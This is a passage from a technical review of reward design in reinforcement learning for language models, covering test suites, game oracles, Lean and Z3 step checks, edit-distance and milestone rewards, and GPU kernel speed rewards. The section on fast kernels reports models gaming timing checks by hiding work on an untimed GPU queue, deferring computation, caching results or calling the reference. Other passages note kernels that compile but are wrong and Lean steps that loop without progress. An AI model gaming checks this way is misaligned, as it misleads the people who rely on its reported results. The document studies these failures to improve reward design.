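These runs don't isolate the effect of the reward. The all-or-nothing run used different tasks, a weaker starting model and an initially untrained prediction network. It also lacked a technique that keeps the model's internal routing the same in training as in sampling. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a matched comparison is still missing. The two runs with partial credit show that the choice of tasks may change the score by several points, though they also differed in length. The 64.0% figure is probably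 slightly too high, because it comes from the best of the checkpoints tested on the same benchmark.

One comparison does hold the reward and the tasks fixed. Yang and colleagues tried GRPO before settling on PPO. With GRPO, the model solved 51.7% of the benchmark after both 10 and 20 steps, and its training reward showed no trend. With PPO, it reached 56.2% by step 10. Yang and colleagues attribute GRPO's weaker result to uniform groups and the resources needed to repeat each long task several times. Partial credit evidently doesn't guarantee progress, though 20 steps is a short trial.

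In the PPO run, the average reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.345 in the first 50 steps, then stayed nearly flat while the benchmark score climbed from around 56% to 64%. The model was satisfying about the same number of assertions in training but completing more whole tasks on the benchmark, so the average of a partial-credit reward can be a poor guide to how many tasks a model completes.

The share of completed tasks rose from 58% to 78% on the benchmark's medium tasks but only from 30% to 33% on its hard tasks, although partial credit was supposed to help most with tasks that the model couldn't complete. On a separate set of 100 hard tasks, the share rose more, from 28.3% to 38.0%. One obstacle was how Yang and colleagues collected attempts. They started 560 at a time, kept the first 512 to finish and canceled the rest, which tended to be the longest and hardest. The canceled attempts earned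 no credit for the assertions they might have satisfied.

Rewarding each assertion can also encourage a model to keep working for too long. In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, attempts kept getting longer as the model tried to pass more tests. In the large run, the average number of turns rose from about 10 to 21 and then leveled off.

### What a passed test proves

Failing a correct test proves that a program has an error, but passing every test in a suite doesn't prove that it has none, because each test checks only one input.

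How strongly a pass suggests that a program is correct depends on the number and choice of tests. If a program gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs, it will pass 10 randomly chosen tests 90% of the time and 100 such tests 37% of the time. The median problem in TACO has only 10 tests. Good test writers don't choose inputs at random, though, and a few well-chosen extreme cases can catch errors that thousands of ordinary ones would miss.

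Fu and colleagues built their method around this weakness. An agent that revised its program only until it passed the public tests solved 64.3% of the problems in LiveCodeBench v6. Their own agent, which uses the same trained model but keeps looking for errors after its program passes the public tests, solved 67.8%. The two agents differ in other ways, but performance also rose substantially when Fu and colleagues required more passing programs in a row before their agent stopped.

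Correct work can also fail. A correct program may exceed the time limit, or a test may require something the instructions never mentioned. When Yang and colleagues had a language model audit 15,000 terminal tasks, the model initially rejected 5,847. Its reasons included hidden requirements, which make correct work fail, and verifiers too weak to catch incorrect work.

If the tests are sound, the all-or-nothing reward has one advantage. A program that passes only seven of eight tests is certainly wrong, and it correctly receives 0. A reward of 1 is less reliable, because a program that passes every test may still have an error that none of them detects.

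Negative-only training takes the asymmetry further by learning only from failures. Suppose two of eight programs pass every test. GRPO gives these two an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58. A negative-only version would set the positive advantages to 0 and keep the negative ones. Because token probabilities add up to 1, making the tokens of failed programs less likely makes others more likely, and those that were already likely gain the most. This moves the model away from proven errors without directly training it to repeat a program that may have passed by luck.

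This should work best for a model that already succeeds most of the time. At a success rate of 90%, a failure carries 3.32 bits and a success only 0.15, so failures supply about 70% of the information in the rewards even though they are rare. At a success rate of 1%, successes supply about 80% of the information, so a model that rarely writes a correct program learns little from each failure.

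## Games, logic and formal proofs: checking every step

A test suite runs only after the program is finished, so its results don't show at which step the model went wrong. In some tasks, a checker can judge the work step by step. It can compare each digit in a Sudoku with the solution, test each deduction in a logic puzzle, or check each line of a formal proof. A reward based on such checks can be verifiable and dense in time, with a score for every step.

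A single final score treats good and bad steps alike. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports step-by-step judgments of 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% were right. These shares are estimates because the judgments didn't come from a formal checker.

### Games with a verdict on every move

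In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to play games one move at a time. Each game has its own program, which they call an oracle, to judge the moves.

Each Sudoku puzzle has 40 blank cells and exactly one solution. A move fills one cell, and the oracle compares the digit with the solution. This is stricter than checking the rules, because a digit can appear nowhere else in its row, column or box and still be wrong.

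In Minesweeper on a 5 × 5 board with five hidden mines, the oracle lists every arrangement of mines that fits the numbers revealed so far. A cell that contains a mine in one of four possible arrangements has a 25% risk. A move is correct if it reveals a cell with the lowest risk or flags a cell that contains a mine in every arrangement. A correct move can therefore hit a mine and lose the game.

For tic-tac-toe, a search program runs 10,000 simulations from the current position, and the oracle accepts the move with the highest estimated value. A revised version of the paper replaces tic-tac-toe with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, and uses a planner as the oracle. Many legal moves in Sokoban make the puzzle unsolvable, such as pushing a box into the wrong corner.

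The checks cost little. The planner needs about 98 milliseconds per Sokoban move, and the Sudoku and Minesweeper oracles need less than one.

### From a verdict to an advantage

In the first version of the method, each move gets a verdict of 1 or 0, and the trainer compares games that started from the same puzzle, turn by turn:

advantage of a move = (verdict − mean verdict at that turn) / standard deviation at that turn

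Suppose eight games of the same Sudoku reach the fifth turn, where six players fill in a correct digit and two fill in a wrong one. Each correct move gets an advantage of +0.58, and each wrong move gets −1.73. A correct move keeps its advantage even if the player later spoils the puzzle.

By the fifth turn, however, the eight boards differ. A hard digit on one board is compared with an obvious digit on another, so the mean is a poor estimate of what the policy normally earns on either board.

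The revised version solves this by sampling four candidate moves for the same board. The oracle's move scores +1, any other legal move 0, and an illegal or unreadable one −1. The trainer subtracts the group's mean and then rescales the results across the whole batch. With scores of 1, 1, 0 and −1, the differences from the mean are +0.75, +0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. The model trains on all four candidates, but the game continues with only one of the highest-scoring moves. If all four get the same score, they produce no update. There is no extra reward for winning, and later moves don't change the reward for earlier ones.

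Because training continues with one of the best candidates, the policy also encounters fewer boards spoiled by its own mistakes. In testing, it has to play on from such boards.

A simplified model shows why scoring each move should help. Suppose a game has T moves, each correct with probability p, and the player wins only if all are correct. The expected number of correct moves is Tp, and the chance of winning is p^T. Their derivatives with respect to p are T and Tp^(T−1), so the final reward responds p^(T−1) times as strongly to a small improvement in p. For 40 moves, this factor is 0.016 at p = 0.9 and 0.68 at p = 0.99, so most of the benefit of scoring each move disappears as the policy becomes reliable. GRPO's normalization partly compensates for the weaker response by enlarging the advantages of rare wins.

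### Results in the games

The table gives results from the first version. Sudoku and Minesweeper results are percentages. The tic-tac-toe result is the average when moving second against a strong opponent, where 0 is the best possible.

| Reward | Sudoku solved | Sudoku cells correct | Minesweeper won | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.9 | 63.2 | 0.8 | −0.35 |
| Final result only | 48.4 | 82.8 | 3.9 | −0.21 |
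| Every move | 56.3 | 85.1 | 10.4 | −0.11 |

Scoring every move gave the best result in each game. But the final reward alone had already raised the Sudoku success rate from 4% to 48%, even though at the starting rate 73% of groups of eight attempts would contain no solved puzzle. In Minesweeper the relative gain was large, but the model still lost nine games in ten. Each model was tested repeatedly, but the reported spread doesn't include variation between training runs.

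Yuan and colleagues also tested the models on seven general reasoning benchmarks. Training on every move raised the average score by 1.2 to 1.7 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for training on the final reward. The gains were uneven across benchmarks. After Sudoku training, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by 7.1 points, which accounted for about 1.0 of the 1.4-point average gain.

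The quality of the oracle mattered more than the number of scores. When the tic-tac-toe search used 100 simulations instead of 10,000, the trained model scored −0.52 moving second, worse than before training. Its average on the seven benchmarks also fell, from 60.9 to 58.5. Even a thorough search can reject good moves in this setup. Every opening move in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw under perfect play, but an oracle that accepts only the move with the highest estimate will usually accept just one of the nine.

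### What Lean reports about a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. A proof begins with a goal, the statement to prove. Each command, called a tactic, closes a goal or replaces it with others, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

*VERITAS* (2026), a paper on searching for proofs, gives an example in which a model must prove that a number n is at least 64, given that n is greater than 10 and is both a square, x², and a cube, t³. The model assumed that n was below 64 and looked for a contradiction. Lean accepted its proof that x must be below 8. The model then tried to show that t was below 4 with a tactic for inequalities, but Lean rejected that step, reporting that the tactic "failed to find a contradiction". Lean also listed the facts established so far and the goal still open. From there, the model proved t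 < 4 another way and completed the proof.

Lean's report contains the accepted steps, the position and cause of the error, and the remaining goals, but training usually uses only whether the whole proof passed. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a binary signal on completed proofs as typical, and *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) gives its reward only after Lean has compiled the full proof.

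In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), the binary reward raised an 8-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate to 62.4% on miniF2F, a collection of 488 formalized problems, but the chance of a correct proof in 32 attempts fell from 72.8% to 71.3%. When Lean's time limit was 13 seconds per proof instead of 60, the single-attempt rate reached only 59.8%, because a correct proof that takes too long to check earns no reward.

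### Training on the verdict for each tactic

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned Lean's report into a score for each tactic:

- 1 if the whole proof is correct,
- −0.05 if the proof fails but Lean accepted this tactic and all those before it,
- −0.1 for the first tactic with an error and every tactic after it.

The last rule reflects how a language model writes a proof, with each line continuing from the ones before it. Everything after the first error therefore builds on an invalid proof, even if Lean reports no error in a later line taken by itself.

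The trainer subtracts the group's share of correct proofs from this score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only on the tactic's first token. That token usually belongs to the tactic's name, which largely determines how the proof continues. With two correct proofs in a group of eight, the weights are:

| Tactic | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct proof | +2.48 | +1.73 |
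| Accepted, in a failed proof | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| At or after the first error | −0.93 | −0.58 |

When a proof fails, the update lowers the probability of its accepted steps almost as much as that of its errors. If all eight proofs fail, plain GRPO produces no update, while this method assigns −0.05 to the first tokens of accepted steps and −0.1 to those of errors, so it discourages everything the model tried.

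Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems the provers solved in 64 attempts on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a collection of university-level mathematics.

| Reward | STP-Lean, miniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover, miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.7 | 19.1 | 57.2 | 17.7 |
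| Complete proof only | 57.9 | 19.0 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Tactics only | 56.8 | 17.9 | 57.8 | 17.6 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Both, one penalty for all failed proofs | 58.7 | 18.1 | not tested | not tested |

The combined reward did at least as well as the complete-proof reward in all four columns, but the margins are small. On miniF2F's 244 test problems, a difference of 1.3 points is about three problems.

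In the last row, accepted and failing tactics get the same penalty, so the reward depends only on whether the whole proof passed, not on Lean's verdicts on individual tactics. STP-Lean still kept 0.8 of its 1.3-point lead on miniF2F, and with 32 attempts it did better than the full method, 57.7% against 57.1%. Much of the improvement on miniF2F may instead come from the extra weight on tactic names and the updates from groups in which every proof fails. On ProofNet, the separate penalties added about one point.

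In earlier work, *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a more detailed reward built from Lean's feedback, but got no favorable results and returned to rewarding success or failure. They instead gave the model the feedback as text, inserting Lean's error message into its context and letting it revise the proof. Their model solved 78.2% of miniF2F's test problems in 128 attempts, two percentage points more than the model they started from.

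### Legal steps that lead nowhere

A positive reward for every accepted tactic might seem natural, but Lean accepts many steps that achieve nothing. Suppose the task is to prove that if n is even, then n² is even. A prover could proceed like this:

1. Rewrite n² as n · n. Lean accepts, and the goal is "n · n is even".
2. Rewrite n · n as n². Lean accepts, and the goal is "n² is even".

Both steps are valid, but they return the prover to where it began, so it could repeat them forever and collect a reward each time. The policy in Gernitis's experiment similarly kept writing plausible steps without reaching an answer. A useful step would be to write n as 2k, because then n² = 2 · 2k², which is even.

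A legal step can also make a proof impossible to complete. Proving either half of "3 = 4 or 3 = 3" is enough to prove the whole statement. If the prover chooses the left half, Lean accepts the choice and leaves the unprovable goal "3 = 4". Kim and Yun interpret their tactic scores as a rough proxy for the chance that a partial proof can still be completed, with an error setting that chance to zero. Choosing the left half also reduces the chance to zero, but it produces no error.

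The number of remaining goals offers some information about progress. Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, used it to train ReProver, a model that proposes one tactic at a time. Their method samples at least eight tactics for the same proof state and has Lean try each one. If a tactic reduces the number of goals by d, its reward is

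reward = 2 ln(1 + e^(d/2))

A tactic gets 0 if Lean rejects it, 0.95 if it adds a goal, 1.39 if it leaves the number of goals unchanged, and 1.95 if it closes a goal. At first, then, a tactic earns most of its reward by being legal. In a group where one tactic closes a goal, two leave the number unchanged and one is rejected, the two that leave it unchanged each get an advantage of +0.29. Once the policy stops producing illegal tactics, those that leave the number unchanged score below the group average whenever another tactic in the group closes a goal.

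Rajaee and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected tactics, a method that teaches legality alone:

| Training | Legal tactics among the top eight | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| ReProver before training | 40.8% | 52.8% |
| Legality, pairs | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Remaining goals, GRPO | 51.0% | 53.2% |

When legality was the only criterion, the model made more legal moves but proved fewer theorems. The training algorithm also differed in this comparison, and Rajaee and colleagues suspect that the pairs taught the model to write needlessly long tactics. Training on the number of goals improved both measures, but theorems proved rose by less than half a point.

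Goal counts can also mislead. Induction replaces one goal with two, a base case and a step from each number to the next, so it would get 0.95, less than the circular rewriting of n², even if the theorem needs induction.

### Logical deductions checked with Z3

For logic puzzles, a solver can test whether a deduction adds anything new. Z3, a widely used solver, takes a list of formal statements and looks for a way to make them all true. To test whether a deduction follows from the clues, a program gives Z3 the clues and the deduction's negation. If they can't all be true, the deduction follows. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) explains that Z3 can also return "unknown" if its procedure is incomplete or runs out of time.

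*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests to classify each step. Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy live in houses 1, 2 and 3, one person per house, which allows six arrangements. The clues are that Ann lives in house 1 and Bo doesn't live in house 2.

| Step | Classification | Arrangements left |
|---|---|---|
| Ann lives in only one house | Follows from the rules alone | 6 |
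| Ann lives in house 1 | Repeats a clue | 2 |
| Bo lives in house 3 | Novel | 1 |
| Cy lives in house 2 | Follows from earlier steps | 1 |
| Cy lives in house 3 | Contradiction | 0 |

A step is novel if it follows from the clues but not from the earlier steps and the rules alone, and doesn't merely repeat a clue. Such a step always rules out at least one arrangement that the earlier steps had left open, and never the true one. Every novel step is therefore progress, though the progress may be very small in a puzzle with millions of arrangements. The definition excludes the step that places Cy, although a reader would want that step in the solution.

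The reward combines these verdicts with the final answer:

base = 0.60 × accuracy + 0.15 × readable formulas + 0.10 × format

process = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency with the answer − 0.15 × contradictions

reward = base + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × process

The process part of the reward counts only if the formal clues can all be true together and determine one answer. Z3 checks every step, but the trainer adds the results into one number per rollout, so this reward is as sparse over time as an answer check.

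The next table gives the percentage of 700 ZebraLogic puzzles solved. These puzzles are like the one about Ann, Bo and Cy, but longer. The prompt format was the same for all three rewards.

| Model | Final answer | Process reward without novelty | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.1 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
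| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

Without the novelty term, the process reward favored steps that agreed with the answer and didn't contradict the clues, and three of the four models did worse than when rewarded for the final answer alone. Adding novelty gave the best result for every model. It also shortened the reasoning, with Qwen3-4B-Thinking needing 22 steps per solved puzzle with novelty and 35 without it. For the smallest model, both versions filled in about 60% of the cells correctly, so they differed almost entirely in how often they got a whole puzzle right.

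Z3's verdicts depend on the policy's own formal translation of the clues. If the policy mistranslates a clue and the result still has a single solution, Z3 can accept deductions that are wrong for the real puzzle. The reward formula limits the effect of such errors, because a wrong answer can score at most 0.60, while a correct one can score up to 1.55. In another system, translation seems to have worked well. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) compared solver verdicts on natural-language steps with GPT-5.5's judgments, and the two agreed on 1,952 of the 1,957 steps for which the solvers reached a verdict.

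*Rubric as Reward*, a study presented at ICLR 2026, scored the answer and the reasoning separately. Its reward has separately weighted criteria for a correct answer, steps that Z3 confirms, and the required format. It also has criteria for use of the premises and completeness, which need judgment. The test questions ask whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown, so a model can easily reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Trained on the separate verifiable criteria, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered 51.8% of 166 hard questions correctly, 6.6 points above the baseline. Combining the same checks into a composite score worked less well. The lead over the baseline is only 11 questions, which is weak evidence for a general rule about reward structure. Models with nearly equal accuracy also differed in the quality of their reasoning, and training raised scores on the criteria that a program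 could check but lowered scores on the others.

### Which verdicts certify progress

The oracles in these tasks guarantee different things when they approve a step:

| Oracle | What approval guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solution | The digit is right, and one fewer cell is blank | Nothing about this move |
| Sokoban planner | The move belongs to a plan that solves the puzzle | Whether the player will follow the plan |
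| Tic-tac-toe search | The move has the highest estimated value | Whether the estimate is right |
| Minesweeper probabilities | The cell has the lowest immediate risk, or certainly contains a mine | Whether the move helps to win |
| Lean, accepted tactic | The step is legal | Whether the proof can still succeed |
| Lean, fewer goals | At least one goal is closed | Whether the others are provable |
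| Z3, valid step | The deduction follows from the formal clues | Whether it adds anything |
| Z3, novel step | It rules out at least one arrangement | How much work remains |

The Sudoku and Sokoban oracles give the strongest guarantees because they can solve the whole task before they evaluate a move. But a program can already solve a Sudoku in a fraction of a millisecond, so training a language model on such games is useful only if the skills carry over to other tasks. For an unproved theorem, the surest way to show that a partial proof can be completed is to complete it. Lean can check that a step is legal without having the rest of the proof, so it can be used on new theorems, but its check doesn't show whether the step makes progress.

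The same gap appears when language models use tools such as search engines. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) criticizes rewards for individual tool calls because they don't account for broader progress and may harm training. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) mostly checks one turn at a time, for example whether a step rests on evidence and whether a computation gives the same result when rerun. A model could pass all of these checks while gathering well-supported facts that are irrelevant to the question.

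## Distance, speed and stated confidence: checks that return a number

Some checks return a quantity instead of a yes or no. A program can count the letters that differ between two strings, time a piece of code, or measure how far a stated probability was from the outcome. The designer has to add a threshold, such as "at least 20% faster", to turn such a quantity into a binary reward. Without the threshold, the reward can take many values, though it usually still arrives only once, when the output is finished.

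### Edit distance to a film quote

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to write one sentence, a line about a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*, without punctuation. The task has no practical use, but success is easy to measure. They drew 10,000 samples from each model before and after training and counted how many contained the sentence.

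Their graded reward uses the Levenshtein distance D, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another:

reward = 1 − D/n

Here n is the length of the longer string. The target has 68 characters. An output that stops after "chocolates" needs 36 insertions and scores 0.47. An output with "was" in place of "is" needs two edits and scores 0.97.

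The alternative reward was 0 for any output without the exact sentence. An output that contained it got between 0.5 and 1, depending on how much extra text came with it. The table shows how often unmodified models wrote the sentence, in percent:

| Model | Before training | Exact match rewarded | Edit distance rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | over 98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
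| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Edit distance clearly helped the two models that rarely wrote the sentence at first. The model that never wrote it in 10,000 samples didn't learn it from either reward, and neither did versions of the models that had first been trained to avoid it. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Clay and colleagues make, which is that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviors with "vanishing support" in the original model. A rate of 0.48% is low, but it still means about one output in 200.

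Qwen3-8B's failure is puzzling because edit distance gives different scores to different wrong outputs, so the groups should have produced updates. Length may be part of the reason. An output of L characters, with L above 68, can score at most 68/L, so a model that writes long answers can raise its reward by writing less. The penalty for drifting from the original model may also matter. If the original model gives the sentence a probability p, writing it every time incurs a penalty of ln(1/p), which is 5.3 for p = 0.0048 but 23 for p = 10⁻¹⁰. The study tested neither explanation.

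An output can also score high and still be wrong. When Qwen3-1.7B had practiced the sentence beforehand, the edit-distance reward produced fewer exact copies than the exact-match reward, probably because a near copy receives almost full reward. Edit distance also ignores meaning. Dropping the first letter of "never" reverses the sense of a phrase but removes only 1/68 of the reward.

### Five milestones for one mathematics problem

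The parallel test in mathematics used one problem from the 2025 AIME competition, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. The pair (0, 0) is counted in both, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

Clay and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter language model check each finished solution for five milestones, from setting up the factors to subtracting the double-counted pair. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A final answer of 117 earned 1 regardless of the model's assessment, and an answer of 118, which results from forgetting to subtract the double-counted pair, earned 0.6. Solutions lost points for repeating themselves without making progress or for leaving out the answer box.

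The paper calls this a process reward model, but it gives one number at the end of the rollout rather than a reward for each step. A learned judge decides on the milestones, so only the rules about the answer are verifiable. The rule for 118 is a rare case where a numerical near miss in mathematics is informative, because it points to one known mistake.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 samples before training, 10.2% after training on the final answer alone, and 92.2% after training with the milestones. The result shows that partial credit can lead a model to an answer it rarely finds, but the model was trained and tested on the same problem, with milestones from someone who knew the solution. Clay and colleagues also refer to "complex generalization", but showing that would require testing the model on at least one other problem.

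A version of the model first trained to avoid the right answer stayed at 0% correct, while its average reward under the milestones rose to about 0.6. The paper interprets this as relearning the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is the most a wrong answer can earn, and a model can get it just by answering 118, so the reward curve alone can't show whether the model relearned the steps or only learned to give that answer.

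### Speed as a score

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs a computation, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. KernelBench is a benchmark of 250 such computations, each with a reference version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The model has to write a kernel that gives the same results in less time.

The usual reward makes correctness a gate and pays for speed only behind it. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used

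reward = 0.3 + (reference time / kernel time) if the kernel is correct, and 0 otherwise

A correct kernel earned 0.8 at half the reference's speed, 1.3 at the same speed and 2.3 at twice the speed. The model could revise its kernel over several turns, and each revision got its own score, so the rewards also came more than once per rollout.

On 100 new tasks, with 16 attempts of eight turns each, the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%. The average speed-up of the best kernel rose from 0.53 to 1.10. The average speed-up over all attempts, counting failures as 0, rose from 0.08 to only 0.40. Baronio and colleagues also tried rewarding kernels that merely compiled or ran. The model then learned to write kernels that compiled but were wrong, much like the empty programs in the section on test suites.

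### Noise and outliers

A measured time depends on the machine and varies from run to run, so other people can recompute a speed reward only approximately. If eight identical kernels are rewarded for speed under GRPO, the normalization turns the small differences in their measured times into full-size advantages. A correctness test would produce no update, because all eight would pass.

To reduce the noise, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, gave each kernel a GPU to itself, ran it and the reference in random order for 30 minutes, divided the measurements into seven batches, and took the median of the batch averages. They threw the result away if the batches disagreed too much, and re-measured suspiciously large speed-ups on a second GPU. They also rounded each result to two decimals in the direction of 1, so that 0.992 became 1.00 and 1.118 became 1.11. This rounding discards mostly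 noise, and it lets equally fast kernels tie.

Outliers cause a different problem. Suppose three kernels have speed-ups of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a timing error gives a fourth a speed-up of 20. The advantages are −0.59, −0.58, −0.57 and +1.73, which almost erases the real differences. If speed-ups are capped at 3, as in *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the advantages are −0.70, −0.58, −0.45 and +1.73. The cap restores some of the differences between the correctly timed kernels, but the mistimed one still gets almost the largest possible advantage. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) instead uses the logarithm of the speed-up, with a ceiling at 16 times, so each doubling up to that ceiling adds the same reward.

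Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, abandoned the continuous score. Their reward has four values:

- −1 for an incorrect kernel,
- 1 for a correct one,
- 2 if it also takes over 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch,
- 3 if it also beats PyTorch's own compiler by that margin.

They compared this with a reward equal to the speed-up over the compiler, or −1 for an incorrect kernel:

| Reward | Correct | Faster than the compiler | Average speed-up over the compiler |
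|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| Four levels | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

The coarser reward produced faster kernels, although it gives no extra reward for speed-ups beyond the top threshold. Dai and colleagues attribute this to outliers in the raw speed-up and its bias toward easy kernels. They trained with PPO, so one task where a tenfold gain is easy could outweigh many where a 10% gain is hard. GRPO's normalization would remove much of that imbalance, which might shrink the four-level reward's advantage. The table also reports only one training run for each reward.

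### Fast kernels that skip the work

In an early run, Li, Sun and colleagues found that 82 of 250 kernels ran their work on a separate GPU queue that the timer didn't measure. The average speed-up appeared to be 18-fold. Other kernels returned an object that did the calculation only when the correctness check read the result, after timing had ended. Some stored earlier results and reused them.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports simpler tricks, such as outputs that called the reference version, or defined a kernel and never ran it. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark where agents submitted kernels, automatic checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. The most common reason was computing at lower precision than the task required.

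Whether lower precision is cheating depends on the rules, but a timing check rewards the time saved either way. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) reports a record-setting kernel that also stores numbers at half precision. The competition's organizers accepted this as within the stated tolerance but warned that it might cause numerical problems in real use.

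An accurately measured speed-up can still make a kernel look better than it is. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) retested kernels from seven leading models. They switched on a faster arithmetic mode in the PyTorch reference and tested each kernel on inputs that were larger, smaller or negative. The average speed-up for GPT-5.5, the best of the models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its correct kernels were on average slower than PyTorch.

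The negative inputs exposed a faulty kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The original tests used no negative numbers, so the kernel passed by returning its input unchanged and recorded a speed-up of 374. But on the problems that chain several operations, the faster reference alone lowered GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra tests lowered it by only another 0.03. Most of the apparent gain on those problems came from the slowness of the original reference, not from cheating. Speed-up also doesn't measure memory use, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than the reference.

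A kernel can also be correct and accurately timed but of little use, which Liu and colleagues call "lazy optimization". In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a trivial sum that took 0.014% of the GPU time and left everything else to PyTorch. During training, the share of kernels that ran faster than the reference kept rising, while the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast leveled off after about 100 steps.

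They responded by measuring something more, the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels:

reward for a correct kernel = 1 + speed-up (at most 3) + share of GPU time

Together with a filter that removed most low-share kernels from training, this let the model improve further. On the chained operations, the proportion of the 8-billion-parameter model's kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference rose from 5.6% before reinforcement learning to 20.0% after it.

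The new term has a flaw, though. It rises when the model's kernel gets slower, because a slower kernel takes up a larger share of the total time. Liu and colleagues argue that the speed-up term outweighs this, which is true only while the speed-up is below its cap of 3. Suppose the reference takes 100 microseconds, and a new version spends 10 in the model's kernel and 10 elsewhere. The new version is five times as fast as the reference and earns 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5. If the kernel took 20 microseconds instead, the new version would be only 3.3 times as fast but would earn 1 + 3 + 0.67 = 4.67. Speed-ups above 3 are rare on these tasks, so the flaw probably did little harm.

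### Training on a single problem

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time and kept only the best solution it found, whereas most training aims at a policy that does well on average over many problems. A run had 50 steps of 512 attempts, many of which started from an earlier solution, and cost about $500. The reward was 1/runtime for kernels and 0 for any invalid solution.

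Their kernel for TriMul, an operation used in predicting protein structures, took 1,161 microseconds on an H100 GPU. The best human entry in a past competition took 1,371. The best kernel found by sampling the same number of attempts without training took 5,390. Their kernel was also faster than the human entries on three other types of GPU that weren't used to compute the reward. In a second competition, the method came close to the best human entry but didn't beat it.

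They also tried Erdős's minimum overlap problem. In this problem, one splits the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size and, for each k, counts the pairs whose difference (a number from the first set minus one from the second) is k. The goal is to find how small the largest of these counts can be, as a fraction of n, when n is very large. Any valid construction proves an upper bound on this fraction, so the reward was 1/bound.

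The best human bound was 0.380927, and Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve had lowered it to 0.380924. Training brought it down to 0.380876. Sampling without training reached 0.380906, which also beat the earlier record. By September 2026, *EvoDuet* (2026) had reached 0.380859, starting from a construction it found on the web. In this task, a construction that passes the validity checks proves its bound, so a lower bound is always a stronger result, however the model arrived at it.

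The size of the reward can still mislead training. Going from AlphaEvolve's bound to the new one raises 1/bound by only 0.013%. An algorithm that maximizes the average reward would gain far more from avoiding invalid attempts than from such an improvement. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore maximized

ln(average of e^(βR))

where R is the reward. As β grows, the best attempts dominate the average. Suppose a safe method always earns 0.9, while a risky one earns 1 in a tenth of attempts and 0 otherwise. The average reward strongly favors the safe method, 0.9 to 0.1, but this objective favors the risky one once β exceeds about 23. No fixed β worked well across tasks, so they adjusted it during training.

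Changing how the score maps to the reward can also emphasize small gains. *CURIO* (2026) uses the inverse of the score as the reward on several similar problems, but on one of them it cubes a linear function of the bound, so the reward rises faster as the bound improves. Both mappings rank valid solutions in the same order.

### A reward for stated confidence

A correct-answer reward encourages guessing, because a wrong answer costs nothing more than admitting ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards: Training LMs to Reason About Their Uncertainty*, which shares the first half of its title with the unlearning paper, had the model state a probability q that its answer was right. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

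reward = c − (q − c)²

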